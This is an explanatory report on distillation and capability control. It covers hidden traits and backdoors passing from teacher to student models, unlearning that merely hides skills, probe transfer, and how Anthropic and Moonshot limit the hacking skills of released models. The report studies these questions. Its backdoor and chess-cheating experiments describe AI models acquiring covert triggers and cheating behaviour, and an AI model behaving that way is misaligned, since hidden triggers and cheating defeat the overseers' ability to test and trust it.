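Whatever the prompts are about, the student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, and to a first approximation it never raises the teacher's loss. The student gains something unless training left the teacher's answers to those prompts unchanged.

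Now suppose the student starts from a different model, whose outputs respond to its weights through another matrix, $K$. Let $d$ be the change that would give this student the trait. The part of its training step that comes from the teacher's trait moves it along $d$ by

$$\eta\, (K d) \cdot (J \Delta_T)$$

Here $J\Delta_T$ is the trait's side effect on the teacher's numbers, and $Kd$ is the side effect the same trait would have on the student's. The two match if the models have the same starting point. Otherwise they may differ, and the product can be positive, negative or close to zero. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar verbal explanation, that the two models must share the structures that turn a bias into a shift in the output.

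A model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose changing the weights by $a$ and $b$ changes its single output by $3a + b$. A trait moves the teacher's weights by (0.1, 0.2), which raises the output by 0.5. With $\eta = 0.1$, a student with the same starting weights takes the step (0.15, 0.05), whose dot product with the teacher's move is +0.025. In a student from another base, the output might instead change by $a - 2b$, and matching the same rise of 0.5 gives the step (0.05, −0.10). Even if (0.1, 0.2) would install the trait in this student too, the dot product is −0.015, so the student moves slightly away from the trait.

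The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after the first step, using a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher trained on digits. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher but trained only to match its three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

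On 78% of training steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine between the update and the direction that would improve digit recognition was 0.0075, where 1 would mean full agreement. When the researchers removed this small component from each update, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. At least in this network, a small, persistent bias in the updates accounts for the whole effect.

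The guarantee also weakens as the teacher moves away from the starting weights it shares with the student. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found in similarly small networks that transfer grew as the teacher trained, then declined once its weights had moved too far.

### Students from a different base

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found a similar result with larger open models. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and used its answers to unrelated questions to train a Nemotron student with 30 billion weights. The student scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for a control. The same Nemotron model was capable of learning the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained on it directly.

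The theorem gives conditions under which transfer must begin, but it doesn't rule out transfer between different base models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer of this kind by training many students under many settings. They used two small models, Pythia with 160 million weights and OLMo with 1 billion, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

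| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

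The medians include only students that beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect, especially in the rows for different models. So the effect does not strictly require a shared base, but in these experiments it was usually small without one.

On-policy distillation gave a less reassuring result. In Tang and colleagues' tests on ordinary text, a teacher's preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Transfer was not consistently stronger when both were the same model. Some of this transfer is easier to explain than that in the number experiments, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" even where the text never mentions bears. In a related test, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained between two sizes of Pythia.

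### Disputed limits and more serious traits

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. If these results held generally, a company that fine-tunes all the weights would have little to worry about.

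Feng and colleagues showed that it was not. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need much higher rates. When the rate was tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 number lists still produced a student that named cats only 3% of the time, but full fine-tuning on 500,000 lists transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect as adding new ones. Nief and colleagues had used only 10,000 lists in each training set, so their failure to find an effect is poor evidence that full fine-tuning is safe with more data.

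Nief and colleagues also found that a student's trait can depend on the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. A student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when tested with the same prompt, but in 13% when tested with no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%. A tester who changes the prompt could therefore miss the trait.

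A fondness for cats is harmless, and a simple instruction can produce it. Dubiński and colleagues tested traits that are harder to produce, using Qwen models with 9 to 35 billion weights. In every case, the student had the same base model as the teacher, and the researchers filtered the student's training data.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Student | Comparison | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
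| Predicting the outputs of a random neural network (share of variance explained) | Word lists and general answers, with probabilities | 0.38 | 0.27 for a straight-line fit | 0.92 |
| Counting letters correctly | General answers, text only | 59.8% | 27.3% before training | 95.2% |
| Answering in French when the prompt contains a woman's name | Number lists, with probabilities | 23.5% | 0% with men's names | 95.5% |
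| Trying to cheat in a chess game | Number lists, with probabilities | 58.3% | 10.9% before training | Nearly 100% |

The French rule is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The student learned both the trigger and the response from lists of numbers. The result in the first row is the strangest, because no model's earlier training could have included that random network, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it.

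These results show that such transfer can happen, but not how often it would happen in a commercial model. No student matched its teacher. In some experiments the researchers confined the add-on to certain layers, which is not standard practice and strengthened the effect. Transfer also depended heavily on access to probabilities. Students trained on text alone learned nothing about the random network except the format of the answers. The backdoor did pass through text alone, but it took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the student then answered in French at most 17% of the time.

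A teacher's preferences can also pass to a student through reinforcement learning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a model with a hidden preference to score a student's answers. The preference reached the student in 18 of 48 test conditions, including some in which the answers were only numbers.

### Whether safe behaviour passes on

Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests in post-training, and later fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data are harmless. *Safety pretraining* teaches refusal earlier. The developer rewrites unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals and moral lessons, and pretrains the model on the result. The refusals then survive more fine-tuning, but the model tends to be less capable.

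Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to pass on the durability without the weakness. The teacher was SafeLM, a safety-pretrained model with 1.7 billion weights, and the student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. After on-policy distillation on safety prompts, the researchers gave the student the usual safety post-training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics to see whether its refusals would survive.

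Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over four sets of attacks, by 5.00 percentage points in the distilled student and by 11.58 in a model that had only had the post-training. The distilled student also averaged 48.2% on tests of general ability, against the teacher's 27.4%. The teacher also improved the safety of larger Llama students, with 3 and 8 billion weights, though they came from a different family.

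Here the student acquired the teacher's strength and largely avoided its weakness, whereas Tu and colleagues' students acquired both. This may be because Shang and colleagues distilled only on safety material, so the student's other abilities came from its own pretraining. The method also matters, as they report that the transfer depended on the student writing the training text, and they cite earlier work in which students trained on a safe teacher's written answers became less safe. All of these results come from small models, and the researchers tested durability against fine-tuning on mathematics, which is a milder threat than deliberate training to remove refusals.

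### Whether safety probes still work

Developers can also watch for harmful requests with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). If a probe built on one model still works on its successors, the developer doesn't have to build a new one for each release.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. DeepSeek had fine-tuned each on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, then applied them unchanged to the distilled versions and to the chat models made by the base models' own developers.

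After distillation and chat training, the internal direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Tsatsos scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set that the probes had never been trained on.

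The probes' original faults remained. On the second set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. AUC also measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so a developer might still have to reset the score at which the probe flags a prompt.

The probe in this study came from the student's starting model, not from its teacher, R1. A company might therefore be able to reuse a probe from its unreleased model on a specialist model fine-tuned from the same weights. It could not apply that probe directly to a smaller student, because the smaller model's activations contain fewer numbers.

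### When a company distils its own model

A company that fine-tunes a copy of its held-back model, or merges specialists back into one model as NVIDIA and DeepSeek do, often has a teacher and student with the same base. It also has the teacher's output probabilities. Hidden traits passed most readily under these conditions. An outsider who copies the model through an API usually has a different base and sees only text, so the company's own derived model is more at risk of inheriting hidden traits than an outsider's imitation.

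Removing suspicious text from the training data is not enough. If the held-back model has learned to cheat on tests, the company should try to correct that before using it as a teacher, and then test the student directly, under the system prompt customers will get. The same caution applies when a company deliberately leaves a dangerous skill out of a public model but trains it on the outputs of a model that has the skill.

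The theorem gives no guarantee when the student is much smaller than the teacher, because the two can't start from the same weights. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, could not have started from Behemoth's. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one they tried, up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. That is mildly encouraging, because companies usually distil from large models to small ones, but the student had only 160 million weights and the preference tested was for bears.

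## Leaving a dangerous skill out of the released model: Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the experiments behind the idea

The most direct way to keep a dangerous skill from the public is to release a model that does not have it. In 2026 two companies took steps to do this for hacking. Anthropic chose not to train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed security material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. Both models are still good at hacking. Researchers have tried more thorough methods, mostly on much smaller models.

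### Claude Opus 5 beside Mythos 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 to the public on 24 July 2026, when the stronger Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and any cybersecurity skill it has probably comes from general improvement. The card's cybersecurity section describes only leaving out hacking exercises, not the larger step of removing security articles and code from the pretraining data.

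There is no evidence that Anthropic distilled Opus 5 from a Mythos model. The card lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data but doesn't name the models, so Mythos 5 may or may not be one of them. Opus 5 is therefore a public model with less of a dangerous skill than the held-back model, but it has not been shown to be derived from that model.

Anthropic compared the models on several hacking tests with its safeguards switched off. An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it.

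| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (open-source programs): any flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs fully taken over | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 (known browser crashes): at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: full working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench (known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine): full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
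| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage operations): completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 finds flaws almost as often as Mythos 5, but turns them into working attacks less often. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5 in the held-back line, also beats Opus 5 substantially on almost all the hacking tests Anthropic reports.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller difference. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking a small, weakly defended company from the inside. Opus 5 completed one such attack in 8 of 10 attempts. No model has completed all 23 steps of the attack on a better-protected network. Opus 5 reached step 22, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

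Nobody defends AISI's networks, which contain ordinary weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Attacking them takes planning and patience more than the ability to write new exploits, so a strong general model may do well without special training. This can't be the whole explanation, because CyScenarioBench also tests long operations and Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 by 13 points on it.

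The two models are about equal in general ability. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 5 did better on three of six coding tasks drawn from AI research. For example, it made one already optimised training program 14.2 times faster, compared with 8.4 times for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did better at writing a compiler, passing 85.3% of the complex tests, compared with 80.9% for Opus 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reported that Opus 5 also beat Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on eight of 13 benchmarks at about half the cost.

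Anthropic's statement about avoiding deliberate training covers cybersecurity, not biology. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.22. Opus 5 was also slightly better than Mythos 5 at designing RNA sequences when it had no earlier attempts to learn from, but slightly worse on most measures when it had some.

Anthropic nevertheless judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in biology, partly because of a small experiment. It gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 attempted the task twice. In one run it gave up on avoiding the similar protein and delivered 17 designs, and in the other it delivered none. It had spent hours building and repairing elaborate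 checks on its own work.

Three runs are limited evidence. The weakness they show is in managing a long project, so later training in project work could remove it without teaching the model any biology. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not reach the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but still applies to it the protections meant for models that might help create known ones.

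### Did avoiding the training make the difference?

These results cannot show how much Anthropic's choice weakened Opus 5 at hacking. Measuring that would require a second Opus 5, identical except for cybersecurity training. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, says the avoided training is part of the reason Opus 5 cannot chain exploits together as Mythos 5 can. He also points to the advantages of a bigger model.

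Anthropic did not target hacking when it trained Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable public model. Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench and completed 33.7% of the multi-stage operations, while Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits and completed 3.3%. The gap shows how much hacking skill depends on general ability, and avoiding the training evidently sets no fixed limit on it.

Despite the gap, Anthropic runs Opus 5 behind nearly the same classifiers as Fable 5. The one relaxation is that any user may ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic allows this because finding bugs in source code is a normal part of writing secure software. The relaxation is also less risky in a model that is weaker at turning bugs into attacks. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, a type of search that attackers need more often because they rarely have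 the source code.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without the data

Moonshot also trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts, which it did not release, and published how the two compare. No such comparison is available for Opus 5. The announcement from Kimi, the company's product site, describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier open-weight model Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot did not make it from a stronger model that it was keeping back.

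Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of leaving a dangerous skill out of a released model. Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as it scaled up post-training. It traced the skill to security-related text in *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public model, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

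The company then tested whether the model could write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also includes the scores of two other open-weight models on the same in-house test.

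| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the new skill in place. Without them, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts reduced that gain by about a sixth.

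The published scores allow three attempts, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, 90.5% and 81% would correspond to about 54% and 43% for a single attempt. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but the cuts would affect somebody with one chance at a target more than the published scores suggest.

The cuts did not obviously weaken K3.1 Pro's general coding ability. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot has published comparisons of the versions with and without the cuts only for hacking, so any small loss in coding ability remains unknown.

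Moonshot's modest aim, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), was that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own test the cuts achieved that, because the released model does not beat DeepSeek's, as the uncut version would have. Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro was weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

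According to NIST, the US standards institute, the older Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that the new model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, which no open-weight model had done before. Neither model completed the hardest network.

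Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, and K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model trained with less security data, performed about equally on these networks within months of each other. AISI points out that Mythos 5 dates from June and is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, so the result is compatible with Moonshot's aim of staying behind the frontier. It is much harder to reconcile with the idea that K3.1 Pro lacks the skill.

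The timing of the cuts may explain part of this. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so leaving security data out of later training could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned in pretraining.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can instead remove dangerous material before pretraining starts. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might be dangerous, then a classifier to decide which of those to drop. The classifier only had to process the flagged documents, and filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute.

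The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. The ones trained on filtered text knew much less about the restricted subjects and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They were also resistant to further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over as many as 10,000 steps. Earlier methods, applied after pretraining, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

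Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use such information when somebody put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A capable model may therefore need only access to good sources to make up for the facts it lacks.

Errors in the filter also matter more as the training data grow. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion training tokens and one in a thousand is dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous text lets through 100 million tokens of it. If it also wrongly drops 1% of the harmless text, the developer loses about 100 billion useful tokens. A stricter filter would let through less dangerous text but drop more useful text.

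With this method, a company that wants a complete model for itself and a filtered one for the public has to pretrain twice, which is expensive.

### Confining the skill to weights that can be deleted

*Gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to produce both models from one training run. The developer sets aside some of the network's weights for the dangerous subject, steers what the model learns about that subject into them, and deletes them at the end.

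In ordinary training every example can change every weight. Let $\theta_k$ be the weights to keep, $\theta_d$ the weights to delete, $L$ the loss on an example and $\eta$ the size of the training step. For an example labelled as dangerous, the developer blocks the change to the weights it will keep:

$$\Delta\theta_k = 0, \qquad \Delta\theta_d = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_d} L$$

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version called *selective gradient masking*. Its new rule is to set $\theta_d$ to zero while the network processes examples labelled as safe, so that the remaining weights learn to work alone. Unlabelled examples can change all the weights. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_d$ to zero.

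The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missed labels. If a dangerous document goes unlabelled halfway through training, the weights set aside for its subject can already predict much of it, so little error remains for the other weights to learn from. Most of what the model learns from the document goes into the weights that the developer will delete. With filtering, any dangerous document that the filter misses trains the whole model.

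Shilov and colleagues tested the method by removing one language from a small bilingual model and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When the labels contained errors, the method struck a better balance between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest than filtering did. Restoring the removed knowledge by further training took seven times as many steps as it did after a common unlearning method.

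This approach appeals to a company with a held-back model because one training run produces both the complete version and the trimmed one. The public model would be a copy of the full model with a piece removed. But the company has to decide what to remove before it starts training, and the published tests used models far smaller than any commercial one. The tests also removed a subject such as biology, which is easier to label than a skill spread through ordinary programming.

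### Why unlearning tends to hide a skill

Most companies already have a finished model and would rather not train it again. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove a skill from such a model. One common method, *gradient difference*, uses a set of texts to retain and a set to forget, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forbidden text badly. Another method trains the model to give every token equal probability on that text. A third, called RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations on the forbidden text and leaves them unchanged on other text.

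All three can make a skill disappear from ordinary use, but a little fine-tuning usually brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether better unlearning would solve this. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the skill to remove. They also trained a second model of the same design, the *oracle*, on English alone. Because the oracle never learned Korean, it shows exactly how the first model should behave after unlearning.

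The researchers then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Developers couldn't remove a skill this well in practice, because they would have no oracle to copy. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. The same happened with models trained to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

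A third model started from random weights and was trained to match the same oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. So the two students had the same teacher and behaved nearly the same way, but differed in what their weights contained at the start.

A toy model with two weights shows why. Let its output on the dangerous task be $g \times a$, where $a$ stands for the skill and $g$ for how strongly the skill affects the answer. Before unlearning, both weights are 1, which gives the full output of 1. Unlearning has to bring the output to zero, and the easy way is to reduce $g$ to 0 and leave $a$ alone. A fresh model has learned neither, so let both its weights be 0.01. Both models now output about zero, so in practice no test of their answers could tell them apart.

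Now train each to bring the output back to 1, reducing half the squared error with a step size of 0.1. The change to $g$ at each step is

$$\Delta g = 0.1\,(1 - ga)\,a$$

and the change to $a$ is the same with the two weights exchanged. In the unlearned model $a$ is still 1, so $g$ rises by 0.1 at the first step, and the output passes one half after 6 steps. In the fresh model both weights start by growing only 10% per step, and reaching one half takes 48. Real networks have vastly more weights, but the difference is of this kind. Training on a model's answers puts pressure on the answers, and the cheapest change that corrects them often leaves the machinery behind them intact.

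### Distilling into a fresh student

Lee and colleagues proposed using this to remove the skill more thoroughly. The developer first unlearns the skill in the ordinary way, then distils the resulting model into a student that starts from random weights. In their tests, the students kept the wanted abilities and resisted recovery of the unwanted ones much better than their teachers did. In some cases they came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

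The student's training text doesn't need to be filtered. Even when the text is in Korean, the student trains on the teacher's next-token probabilities, which carry almost no information about Korean after unlearning. The skill remains inside the teacher but no longer affects its outputs, so a student trained only on those outputs has little to rebuild it from. This is consistent with the theorem on subliminal learning, which guarantees transfer only when teacher and student start from the same weights.

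The protection depends on how the developer distils. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to match both Behemoth's probabilities and the real next token. With a loss like that, a student would learn Korean from any Korean text in the training data, however well the developer had suppressed Korean in the teacher. The developer would also have to filter out the Korean text, or train on the teacher's probabilities alone.

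The quality of the teacher also affects the student distilled from it. On arithmetic, the method that equalises probabilities left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted sums and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. The teacher produced with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to recovery of the unwanted skill.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), Shang and colleagues report that their small safety-pretrained teacher also made unlearning more robust in a student that kept its own pretrained weights. If this holds for larger models, it would need much less training than starting with a fresh student, because the student would not have to relearn everything else.

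### What a fresh start costs

A student with random weights has to relearn the language, the facts and everything else the teacher knows. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old weights without erasing them. Their method, called UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is a copy of the teacher, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is entirely new. In one set of tests the researchers used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so each weight kept 40% of its value and gained a little noise. Distillation then repaired the damage.

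More damage made the lost skill harder to recover but also took longer to repair. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough to make Korean noticeably harder to recover, while multiplication and division required at least 0.55, perhaps because those skills share more with the addition and subtraction that the model had to keep.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute of training from scratch, by the researchers' count. But they counted training steps, and a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher has to process the text too. Running a model takes about a third of the compute of training it, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to each step. Including the teacher, UNDO would take about 80% to 107% of the compute of retraining.

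The saving in labels is more certain. Filtering requires a decision about every document in the pretraining data, whereas unlearning needed labelled examples amounting to about 0.01% of it. A company already planning to distil a smaller public model has also budgeted for most of the compute. It would only have to unlearn the skill in a copy of its held-back model before distilling from that copy.

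The results on a more realistic model are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and hacking. The lost knowledge became harder to recover under seven kinds of further training, but the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between resisting recovery and keeping general knowledge. The researchers suspect they did too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a much larger run.

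### Does general ability bring the skill back?

The main objection to all these methods is that dangerous skills consist mostly of useful ones. A person who understands operating systems, reads unfamiliar code well and keeps trying after failures already has most of the skills a hacker needs. The same may be true of models, in which case a developer can remove the danger only by making the model worse at useful tasks.

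The gradients used earlier for side effects between skills make this more exact. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the coding score and $g_h$ is the gradient of the hacking score, a step directly against $g_h$ to remove hacking lowers the coding score in proportion to $g_c \cdot g_h$. The more coding practice improves hacking, the more removing hacking this way lowers the coding score.

A developer can do better by choosing a step that doesn't affect coding. To find it, the developer takes the step against $g_h$ and subtracts the part that lies along $g_c$. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two directions, the remaining step keeps a share $\sin^2\varphi$ of the effect on hacking. That share is 100% when the directions are perpendicular and 36% when they largely overlap, with $\cos\varphi = 0.8$. To a first approximation, then, a developer can remove what is specific to hacking without harming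 coding, but not what the two share.

The two products fit this pattern. Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 in general ability and nearly matches it at finding flaws, which is close to ordinary code review. It falls behind at writing exploits, which ordinary programmers rarely do. Moonshot removed the security data but kept the coding data, and most of the hacking skill remained. I give the Kimi result more weight because it compares two versions of one model.

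Defenders of removal can answer that even a partial loss of the skill is useful. Moonshot wanted only to avoid pushing open-weight models further than others had already gone, and a 9.5-point reduction achieved that on its own test. This standard is reasonable for one release but weak for the industry, because if every developer stays just behind the leader, they all still improve at the leader's pace. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

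Removal is more likely to work when the danger comes from particular facts. A model can be good at biology without knowing how a specific pathogen behaves, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities when they filtered such facts out. But their models were small, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from what it does know, or find them with a search tool. Opus 5's performance on unpublished biological sequences shows how far general reasoning can already go on problems whose answers are not in any training text.

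Anyone who holds a model's weights can also try to train the skill back in. This looks fairly easy for K3.1 Pro, since the same starting model reached 90.5% when Moonshot left the data in, and security text is easy to find. Filtering and fresh student models make recovery slower and more expensive, which may stop an amateur but not a well-funded group.

Removing a dangerous skill offers more protection when the model runs on the company's own servers. Customers of Opus 5 cannot retrain it freely, and classifiers still restrict their access to whatever skill it has. If somebody gets past the classifiers or steals the weights, the missing skill limits the damage, so even incomplete removal is worthwhile if it does little harm to the model's other abilities.

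## One model under two names: Claude Mythos for selected partners and Claude Fable for the public

A company can also leave a dangerous skill in its model and control who gets to use it. Anthropic does this with its most capable line of models. Vetted organisations use the model under the name Claude Mythos. The public version, Claude Fable, runs on the same weights, but classifiers keep it from answering questions on a few dangerous subjects.

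### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Before that, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, a precaution it had not taken with any earlier model. In later tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

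On 7 April the company announced that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access to the members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, who may use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

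Anthropic's published safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to hold the model back. The company chose to do so, and decided that a wider release would require safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Some people outside the company supported the restriction, including the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

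On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It chose partners whose failure would do the most damage, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a company that decides who may use the best tool for finding flaws also partly decides whose software gets repaired first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access and that OpenAI was already vetting users in a similar way.

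Anthropic's 2 June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), also says that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and called its safeguards robust enough. The company had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, so the work may have finished quickly, or the earlier statement may have been out of date. Either way, the public had little notice of how Anthropic judged that it had met its own condition.

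### How Fable handles a request

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 together on 9 June. Its system card describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights, but Anthropic planned at least three. Fable has all the safeguards. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners. It also planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biology researchers, while keeping the cybersecurity ones in place.

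Classifiers check both the requests people send to Fable and what the model writes. They look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, and for attempts to distil the model. Since 11 June they have also openly flagged work on building frontier AI models. If a classifier fires, Fable does not answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and the user gets a notice. Developers who use Fable through the API receive a blocked response unless they set up this fallback themselves, according to Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released*.

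On flagged subjects, the public therefore gets the skill of Opus 4.8. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 rarely produced a full exploit, while Mythos 5 usually did. The classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks in Anthropic's own tests, which included no attempts to evade them.

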